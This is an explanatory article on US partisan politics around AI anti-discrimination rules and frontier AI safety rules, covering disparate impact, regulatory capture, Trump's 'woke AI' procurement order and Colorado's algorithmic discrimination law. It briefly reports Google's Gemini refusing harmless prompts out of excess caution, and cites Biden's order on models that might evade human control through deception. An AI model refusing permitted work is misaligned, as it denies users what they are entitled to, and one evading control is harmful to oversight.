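# Partisan labels on AI fairness rules and frontier AI safety rules in the United States

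## Two kinds of AI rule and the labels attached to them

American lawmakers have written two kinds of rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that have little in common beyond the technology. One kind addresses discrimination, because an AI system that screens job applicants or prices insurance may disadvantage people of one race or sex. The other addresses catastrophe, because the most capable AI models might help someone build a weapon or might escape their developers' control. Since 2023, politicians and investors have attacked both. Critics of the anti-discrimination rules speak of "woke AI", meaning AI systems, or rules about them, that impose progressive views on race, sex or identity. Critics call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers", or say their proposals amount to regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it regulates. Whether these attacks have stayed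 separate or merged into a single opposition to "AI regulation" affects what Congress and the states can still pass, because a party that rejects all AI regulation has no reason to bargain over part of it.

### Who must do what

A fairness rule is a legal duty to prevent, test for or disclose discrimination by an AI system. It mostly applies to the organization that uses the system to make decisions about people, such as an employer, lender or insurer, and sometimes also to the firm that built it. Illinois passed an early example in 2021. Employers there who rely on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires to a state agency. The duty does not depend on how powerful the software is, because a simple résumé filter can discriminate as easily as an advanced model.

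A frontier safety rule is a legal duty on the developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models to assess, disclose or limit catastrophic risks. It binds a handful of companies, and the harm it addresses would fall on the general public and mostly has not happened yet. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, for instance, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. A shop that uses one of their models to sort job applications has no duties under that law, though it may have many under a fairness rule.

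### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Fairness rules take their idea of discrimination largely from employment law, which recognizes two forms. An employer who rejects women because they are women commits disparate treatment, and a plaintiff must prove the intent. Disparate impact requires no intent, only a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group, as a minimum height requirement does to women. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts that the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact as a ground of liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and that Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. Algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group through the use of an AI system, can take either form. Most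 of the argument is about impact, because a hiring model has no motive and may never receive the applicant's sex as an input, but can still learn to favor traits that the men in its training data happened to share.

The usual test comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. In its hiring guidelines, the EEOC (1978) told employers to compare groups' selection rates. Federal agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a hiring tool passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold. The tool would have had to pass 48 women to meet it.

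This rule of thumb can mislead in both directions. If five men and five women apply, and three men and two women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would erase the gap. The guidelines discount differences based on such small numbers. If a tool screens 100,000 men and 100,000 women and passes 60% of the men and 50% of the women, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the threshold, but chance could not plausibly explain a shortfall of 10,000 women. Such a difference may still count under the guidelines if it is both statistically and practically significant.

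A low ratio does not settle whether a tool is lawful either. An employer may defend the tool by validating it, which means showing that it measures or predicts job performance, and should choose an equally valid tool with less adverse impact where one exists. A developer who treats the ratio as the entire test ignores both validation and alternative tools. Raghavan and Kim, in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, observe that many efforts to make models fair refer to the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance.

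The federal government is now attacking the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and on June 9, 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Its lawyers argued that the guidelines foster the discrimination they are meant to address, because employers who face liability for unequal outcomes will feel pressure to hire by race. Their reading would change what each side must show in the example above. The rejected women would have to show that the tool itself caused the gap and name an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. The employer would need to show only that the tool is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

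Other agencies moved the same way. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, and the Education Department dropped the standard for schools, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July. The EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII, however, and people can still bring private suits and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out. States can therefore keep basing fairness rules on disparate impact, though the federal government regards the concept as an inducement to racial discrimination,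 whether or not AI is involved.

### Regulatory capture, Baptists and bootleggers

The charge against frontier safety rules comes instead from economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political power will often prefer control over the entry of rivals to a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter to share the subsidy. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. These limits did protect roads, and states with better highways allowed heavier trucks. But states also allowed heavier trucks where the average railroad haul was long, because trucks competed least with trains there. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations,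 and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His evidence also fits poorly with the popular version of capture, in which giant firms write rules to crush small ones. He thought that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, and showed that the 1959 oil import quotas gave the smallest refiners 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. The economist Sam Peltzman has offered a milder theory that is closer to the present complaint, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule may make people safer on balance and still favor large firms, because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily. Peltzman's examples are the federal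 requirement that new drugs be proven safe and the 2010 banking reforms, which led many smaller banks to exit.

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, which Yandle wrote in 1983 when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offers an explanation of how such rules find support. As a reviewer of federal regulations in the 1970s, he had met industry representatives who feared that the government might repeal costly rules. He named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws out of conviction, which gives politicians a public concern to endorse. Bootleggers support them because they profit when their competitors close for the day.

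In the AI version of the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, the Baptist is a researcher who fears catastrophe and the bootlegger is a leading developer that can afford the paperwork. California's frontier bills brought that accusation into state politics. According to the Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience*, the theory holds that a regulation needs both groups to emerge and endure. If that is right, good and bad rules alike have bootleggers behind them, so finding one proves little. A serious charge of capture needs evidence that the burden falls on rivals and that the firm sought the rule for that reason. Capture is possible even when a company's statements are sincere, and profits alone do not prove it. Even if capture were proven, the researchers could still be right about the danger.

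### How a new issue becomes partisan

Neither argument is inherently partisan. A left-wing critic of big business could use Stigler's theory as well as a libertarian could, and Idaho Republicans have voted to regulate algorithms. Partisan coding, the process by which people come to see a policy as belonging to one party, therefore needs explaining. Much of it comes from party cues, the signals party leaders send their supporters about what position to take, but a new issue has no cues yet.

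AI was such an issue when Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied it in state legislatures for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. They also did case studies of four laws enacted between 2019 and 2022, one from Idaho, one from Illinois and two from Colorado. For each law, they read or listened to the hearings and traced the votes.

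They argue that an issue like AI stays bipartisan until something ties it to an older dispute. They name four possible triggers: how lawmakers define the problem, which policy tool a bill uses, who supports or opposes it, and which established policy field it falls under. They call such a field a subsystem. Insurance and criminal justice are examples, each with its own long-time participants and disputes. Because AI cuts across many subsystems, a bill's sponsor can look for the one where the politics are most favorable, a tactic the researchers call subsystem shopping.

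A bill in Idaho shows why it matters how a problem is defined. In 2019 Representative Chaney, a Republican, proposed that software for deciding which defendants to release before trial must be shown to be free of bias. Opponents disputed that any racial bias existed. Chaney and his allies then recast the problem as a "black box", dropped the bias requirement, and asked only that the public be able to inspect the documents behind these tools. The legislature passed that version unanimously. The trade association of bail insurers, whose business shrinks when courts release people without bail, had helped to draft the bill, and testimony from a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union won over doubters. Yandle described this pattern, in which moral advocates and businesses that stand to gain support the same rule. In Idaho it arose in a dispute about bias and transparency, not frontier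 models.

In Illinois, Republican opposition depended on the policy tool. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. A 2021 amendment added a duty to report applicants' race, and a small group of Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions and another Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as a minimal burden.

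Colorado's two laws differ on almost every factor that matters in the theory. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a 2021 bill on racial discrimination in insurance pricing or demanded radical amendments to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A seemingly tougher bill in 2022 restricted facial recognition by police and in schools. Six academics supported it, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and some of the Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for it.

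The survey answers are consistent with this agreement on generalities. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed on how to regulate, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. These figures are rough because only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so the Democratic figure could shift by ten points if a handful of them had answered differently. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also care about it more than their colleagues do.

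Jacobson and colleagues say the agreement narrowed for three reasons: AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already had positions, such as racial justice; lobbying became more coordinated; and lawmakers moved on from notice and consent to stronger tools, on which the parties had never agreed. The early harmony may have been partly an illusion, since a Republican could accept a notice requirement as a way to endorse AI in hiring with little added burden, while a Democrat could accept the same text as a first step toward further rules.

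The evidence that the parties agreed early on is stronger than the evidence that their agreement later narrowed. Illinois moved toward partisanship between 2019 and 2021, but Colorado moved away from it between 2021 and 2022. For later years, Jacobson and colleagues rely on opinion research and federal events outside their own data. Accounts from 2026 conflict. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) says that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws clarified the ideological alignments. A month earlier, Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) described legislators of both parties working together on AI in the states. Both accounts can be right if state legislators did not follow a cue from Washington.

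The researchers also examined only laws that passed, so they could not see bills that failed because of partisanship. None of their cases involves a frontier safety rule, and the survey has no respondents from California, where much of the fight over such rules took place. Extending the triggers to frontier safety is therefore an inference, though a useful one. A fairness rule names race or sex, subjects on which the parties already disagree, whereas they have no history of disagreeing about engineered viruses or runaway models. Opponents of a frontier safety rule have to object instead to its cost or to the people behind it, and "doomer" and "regulatory capture" are both ways of discrediting those people. If this reasoning is right, the two kinds of rule should start out with different labels.

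### Three tests of merging

Labels that start apart can still merge, and three questions help to tell whether they have.

A speaker joins the two complaints, at least in rhetoric, by applying both labels to the same target, as when an official calls a company both woke and a peddler of doom. Two critics who each use a different label do not join them.

A single order, lawsuit or bill may affect both kinds of rule. One way is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal ban on state AI laws would override fairness rules and frontier safety rules together, even if its drafters objected to only one of them. Such a measure's exemptions and its sponsors' stated reasons deserve as much attention as its scope.

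The most demanding and most direct test of partisan coding is whether the legislators and voters who oppose one kind of rule also oppose the other, since a speech or an order can link the two kinds without persuading anyone. Votes and surveys can be used to test this only where they treat the two kinds separately. A poll on "AI regulation" in general cannot distinguish people who reject both kinds from people who have only one in mind.

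## The federal order against "woke AI"

Federal work on algorithmic discrimination began before chatbots became popular. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) listed five protections people should have when automated systems affect their rights or opportunities: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The office, which advises the president, defined algorithmic discrimination to include unjustified "different treatment or impacts", which covers disparate impact. It urged developers and users to assess equity during design, test for disparities before and after release, and publish the results. The document opens with a disclaimer that it is non-binding and does not constitute government policy.

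### Civil rights and frontier safety in one order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order covered both civil rights and frontier AI safety. Its first principle was that AI must be safe and secure, and it listed biotechnology and cybersecurity among the most pressing risks. Another principle committed the administration to equity and civil rights and said it would build on steps such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

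The frontier provisions of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) bound companies directly. They applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, automate serious cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defense, to require these developers to report to the Commerce Department on their training runs, the protection of their models against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological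 sequences.

The civil rights provisions mostly instructed federal agencies, and they clarified existing duties for landlords and employers more than they created new ones. Biden told the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of existing laws against discrimination involving AI. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department had 180 days to explain how tenant-screening software might violate the Fair Housing Act.

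The two sets of provisions overlapped only in the definition of red-teaming, which lists discriminatory outputs among the flaws to look for. But because Biden had put both in one executive order, a successor could revoke them together, and an opponent of either could campaign against the whole order.

### Early complaints about ChatGPT and Gemini

The word "woke" entered the debate through complaints about ChatGPT. OpenAI released the chatbot in late 2022, and within months conservatives were posting its answers as evidence of liberal bias. USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) described a test in which it refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes, on the grounds that it did not produce partisan content, but praised Joe Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". It also refused to use a racial slur to avert a hypothetical nuclear apocalypse. Jake Denton of the Heritage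 Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked what would happen if people began using such a chatbot instead of Google and Wikipedia.

The complaint had some basis. Albergotti (2023), a technology reporter at Semafor, conceded that ChatGPT's answers had at times been pretty woke, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted "shortcomings around bias". OpenAI changed the product, though no law required it to. By July, a writer for the conservative outlet The American Mind (2023) found that ChatGPT would readily praise Trump and hedged almost too much on political questions.

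Critics got a more vivid example in February 2024, when Google Gemini's new image generator produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to depict white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google then stopped Gemini from generating images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong' following widely panned image generator*, and published an explanation the next day.

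Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range makes no sense, such as a particular historical setting. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, so it treated some harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them. Google had reason to stress accident over intent, but Raghavan conceded the critics' main factual point, that the company had chosen to adjust who appeared in the pictures, a choice that involved no employer, lender or fairness rule.

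### The 2024 platform and Senator Cruz

Trump promised at a rally in late 2023 to repeal Biden's order, and the Republican Party adopted the promise in its July 2024 platform. The platform called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. In place of the order, the party offered AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The two-sentence passage mentions neither discrimination nor catastrophic risk. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) reported that the Republican National Committee did not explain its objection further.

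The Republican Party's opposition to Biden's AI order went further than its voters' views. Defense One cited an Ipsos poll from the previous fall in which over 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, such as standards and tests to make AI safe. Republicans were less supportive of its measures for AI in criminal justice and health care. That may mean that the civil rights provisions were more partisan, although few people would tell a pollster that they oppose making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the Biden White House had politicized the issue by acting alone, through a 110-page order, when momentum for bipartisan legislation was growing in Congress.

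That same month, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made his party's objection more specific. The committee was considering a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. The Biden administration had created the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test new models and develop standards. Cruz said that "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs" were hyping dangers that were "all theoretical", according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. He also proposed an amendment to stop federal agencies from issuing guidance that developers should assess disparate impact or that AI should be "designed in an equitable way", which is almost the Blueprint's exact wording.

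MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also reported that Cruz called the institute itself "radical" and objected that NIST had listed the amplification of societal biases among AI's risks. Transformer reported that the equity amendment passed, while MeriTalk described several of his amendments against Biden's order as unsuccessful, but the two outlets may have been referring to different amendments. Cruz opposed the bill on two separate grounds, attacking frontier safety as corporate hype and the fairness guidance as overreach.

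### The repeal and the renamed institutes

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Three days later he signed a second order (Federal Register, 2025). It calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and for a review of all agency actions taken under Biden's order, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American AI dominance. Trump's stated reasons were ideology and barriers to innovation, and he gave no reason specific to the reporting duty for frontier developers, which was revoked with the rest of Biden's order.

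The change soon reached the AI Safety Institute's outside partners, a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the members a revised research agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. The previous version had encouraged work on finding and fixing discriminatory behavior in models. The new one asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which closely follows the wording of Trump's January order. The claim that the government told members to drop both "safety" and "fairness" from their work comes from this report, reposted as *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, but goes further than what Wired reported.

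Other evidence fits this account. NIST's original call for members listed responsible AI among the kinds of expertise it wanted. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. The list of skills changed, but nothing in these reports shows that NIST forbade anyone to study safety or fairness. Researchers who want to stay in a government program may still avoid these topics.

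The administration then renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported in late May that the new name would keep the word "safety", and noted that both parties had regarded the institute as important. A year later NIST took "safety" out of the consortium's name too, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium still works on bias and safety under its new name. One of its six task groups covers the bias and limitations of generative tools, and another covers chemical and biological security, which NIST (2026) described as a restart of an earlier group.

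Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after a summit in Paris at which Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation and both the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on responsible AI. The institute explicitly gave up its focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation, as Fortune (2025) reported, but kept its focus on serious security risks. The British change suggests that a government can drop fairness work and still address catastrophic risk, whereas NIST's revised agreement removed the language on both.

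### What the July 2025 order requires

Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025, at an AI summit in Washington, where he said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, only if its developer followed two principles (Federal Register, 2025).

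The principle of "truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them.

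Trump's definition of DEI has four elements, and they are very different in kind:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating the representation of races or sexes in a model's outputs
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
- discriminating on the basis of race or sex

An agency can check an answer for distorted facts, and manipulated representation fairly describes what Gemini did. The list of concepts is harder to apply, because a model has to use a concept to explain it, and the order does not specify whether a neutral summary of research on unconscious bias would "incorporate" the idea. The definition also includes discrimination by race or sex, which fairness rules exist to prevent, so it puts discrimination and some of the ideas people use to criticize discrimination under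 the same name.

The order gives three examples. The first is plainly Gemini, which altered Vikings, popes and Founding Fathers in its images. In the second, a model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other races. Trump attributed this to "another AI model", but Fox Business had run a headline about the same kind of refusal by Gemini. In the third, a model's answer was that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, a variant of the puzzle that users had put to ChatGPT in 2023. All three examples concern the output of a chatbot or image generator, and none involves a hiring tool, a loan or a state law.

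The order applies only to the models that agencies buy, so a developer could sell the government one model and the public another. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private marketplace but must not itself buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Some accounts overstated the order's scope. Michigan Public described a ban on contracts with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, and Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) claimed that any AI company doing business with the government must itself be free of DEI.

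### The guidance to agencies

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend and buy, issued the details on December 11, 2025, about three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", so a vendor who read only the guidance would find a rule against ideological dogmas of any kind.

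Agencies must ask a vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document or "card" on the model, system or data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Depending on how they plan to use the model, they may also ask about training, system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* presented measuring bias as a general requirement for vendors, but the guidance makes requests for bias test results optional.

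Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where feasible. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can cancel the contract, and under Trump's order the vendor then pays for removing the system. National security systems are exempt, but the office encourages agencies to apply the requirements to them too. The guidance expires after two years unless the office's director extends it.

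Hickok (2026) argued in Lawfare that the guidance is too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts existing contracts under little scrutiny.

### Outputs, training choices and laws

By 2025 people were using "woke AI" for three different things, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Outputs are the easiest part of a model to examine. Anyone could see that Gemini's images of Vikings were inaccurate, and critics of any political view could object to them for that reason alone.

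Critics of a developer's training choices need to know why a model produced a given output. Trump's order attributes Gemini's errors to training that put DEI above accuracy. Raghavan attributed them to Google's failure to limit its tuning for variety. Both accounts describe a choice Google made about representation, but they differ on its motive and how far it intended the result. The order's neutrality principle forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally, so a violation depends on intent, which a bad picture does not prove.

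Discrimination laws cover a different subject from the order, since a hiring tool can break a fairness rule without producing any text. But Trump connected the two subjects in his July speech, calling Biden's attention to equity "toxic" DEI ideology that had meant the end of AI development, according to Brookings. In his AI Action Plan, published the same day, he told NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Cruz had made the same connection a year earlier in his amendment on disparate-impact assessments.

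The procurement rules do not repeal any of these laws. The budget office explicitly excluded regulation of AI outside government from its guidance, which leaves Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, for example, to the separate order on state laws that Trump issued in December 2025. The administration also did not abandon civil rights in its own use of AI. In April 2025 it had told agencies to maintain strong safeguards for them, according to AGORA's copy of *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. However, the December guidance lets agencies ask vendors to disclose any change they made to a model to comply with the regulations of a government other than the federal one. That would include changes made for a fairness rule or for California's frontier safety rule.

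### The dispute over whether the order imposes an ideology

Critics said the order does what it claims to prevent. A Brookings commentary called it "coerced ideological compliance" and argued that its key terms are so vague that developers must guess what the president considers woke, which raises a First Amendment problem. It also asked whether developers who try to reduce discriminatory outcomes, in hiring or health care for instance, would lose federal contracts. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) found the order's implications for Black communities deeply concerning.

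The charge of vagueness is well founded. DEI is the only dogma the order names, and the concepts it lists all come from one side of American politics. Brookings cited Andrew Bailey as an example of where this could lead. As Missouri's attorney general, Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta alleging bias because their chatbots ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He treated an unflattering opinion as a departure from objective fact. A federal official could read "truth-seeking" the same way, though Bailey was not enforcing Trump's order.

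The order's defenders can fairly reply that the government, like any customer, may choose what to buy. In the order, Trump also told the budget office to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about their judgments, so a developer can keep those judgments if it discloses its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A rule that accepts disclosure in place of change is a mild form of compulsion. But the truth-seeking principle offers no such alternative, so a vendor could still lose its contract over a dispute about what counts as a fact about race or sex.

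Defenders can also point to evidence that models did lean left. The poem test was crude but sensibly designed, since it changed only the politician's name and compared the results. The budget office recommends the same method, giving paired prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test. But a single pair is weak evidence, because the model may have had a problem specific to Trump rather than a general slant. Establishing a general slant would take many pairs on many subjects. Altman's admission of bias is stronger evidence, since he had no interest in making it, but he didn't say in which direction the bias ran. OpenAI had also changed ChatGPT's behavior by the middle of 2023, so these early tests are poor evidence about the models that agencies buy now.

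Even measuring an AI system's slant would not show what a neutral answer looks like. Denton, who thought OpenAI had "overcorrected" to the left, agreed that no AI software can be politically neutral. If so, the order requires something no vendor can fully supply, and officials will have to decide how much slant to accept and in which direction.

Brookings added that the burden will fall hardest on small developers, who cannot absorb legal risk as Google or Microsoft can. Opponents of frontier safety rules make the same argument, and it deserves the same scrutiny here. A small firm could produce the four minimum disclosures cheaply and within days. The larger burden is uncertainty about what an agency will call "ideological". A vendor that cannot afford to lose a contract over that judgment has reason to interpret the word cautiously, and if it sells one model to all its customers, its caution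 will affect the private ones too.

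## Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Trump's procurement order can affect private companies only through their government contracts. Colorado had gone further in May 2024, when it became the first state to adopt a broad fairness rule for hiring, lending, housing and several other fields. No company ever had to comply with the law, because legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, five weeks after Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. By then federal officials were attacking the law as "woke", which had not been among the main business objections in 2024.

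### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems. A system, however simple, was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it materially affected a Colorado resident's access to a job, a loan, housing, insurance, education, health care, legal services or an essential government service, or the cost or terms of any of these. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it helped someone decide, and it could change the outcome.

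A résumé score that a recruiter consults before choosing whom to interview would therefore count. Unless someone used them to make such a decision, spreadsheets and spam filters would not count, and neither would question-answering chatbots whose use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content.

Legislators defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability, religion or another protected trait. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to existing discrimination law, so an unequal result alone did not qualify. The two main exceptions let a company use a system solely to test itself for discrimination, or solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

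Both the developer of a high-risk system and its "deployer", the organization using it, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Under this standard, which comes from negligence law, a company that took sensible precautions could comply even if its system turned out to discriminate. A developer's duty covered only the uses it had intended and contracted for.

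If an employer with 500 staff had bought a résumé-screening tool, the developer would have given the employer a summary of the training data, the tool's known limitations and an account of how it had tested the tool for discrimination. The employer would then have set up a risk-management program, for which it could follow NIST's voluntary framework, and completed an impact assessment. The assessment had to describe the tool's purpose, data and performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken against that risk. The employer would have repeated the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the tool.

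Employers had to notify applicants before using the tool to help decide whether to hire them. If the tool contributed to a rejection, the applicant could learn the main reasons, correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. An employer that found the tool had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Under certain conditions, deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessment.

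Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. A company that had met the documentation and other requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. A company could also defend itself by finding and fixing a violation and following a recognized risk framework. The penalty was $20,000 per violation, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

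### The vote and the complaints about cost

According to LegiScan's *CO SB205* (2024), all nine sponsors were Democrats, but the vote did not follow party lines exactly. The House passed the bill 41–22, with about six Democrats joining most Republicans against it, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The final Senate vote was 28–7, with one Democrat and six Republicans opposed and the other Republicans in favor. Five days earlier, the Senate had passed its own version 23–11, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

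Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill on May 17 with a letter listing his reservations. He worried about a "complex compliance regime", the effect on a growing industry, and a patchwork of state laws that he wanted Congress to preempt. He also objected on principle, writing that most discrimination laws focus on intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent", and he urged legislators to reconsider that choice. R Street's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quoted this objection with approval. Of his objections, this one is closest to the later "woke" complaint because both target disparate impact, but Polis did not accuse anyone of imposing an ideology.

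Business groups complained about cost, uncertainty and haste. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill because small firms might stop using AI tools to avoid litigation and compliance costs. *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a joint letter from the American Financial Services Association and 15 other organizations, objected that the bill had passed the legislature in less than four weeks. Connecticut had dropped its matching bill, so Colorado would be alone. The Colorado Technology Association told Polis that the definition of AI could cover all software, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). The association also expected people to appeal any decision they disliked, because they could not tell whether an algorithm had discriminated. These objections would also apply to a law on data security, for example.

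Some consumer advocates thought the law too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, criticized its enforcement provisions and its exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets. He also said it basically originated in model legislation from Workday, a maker of human-resources software. Workday replied that it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. The bill's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, acknowledged Connecticut's influence on his text. Workday congratulated Polis on signing the bill.

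An opponent could have called this regulatory capture, arguing that Workday, a hiring-software vendor, supported regulation for its own commercial gain. The evidence would have been thin, since nothing here shows that Workday wanted to burden its rivals. But businesses did not raise the possibility in their letters, although critics of frontier safety rules have emphasized similar corporate support for those rules.

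Less than a month after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to revise the law. In an open letter dated June 13 (State of Colorado, 2024), they conceded that it might impose "prohibitively high costs" on local companies. They proposed to narrow the definition of AI, move duties from small deployers to developers, and replace advance disclosure with ordinary investigations after the fact. This was a large change for Weiser, whose office had earlier testified that the bill had too few safeguards.

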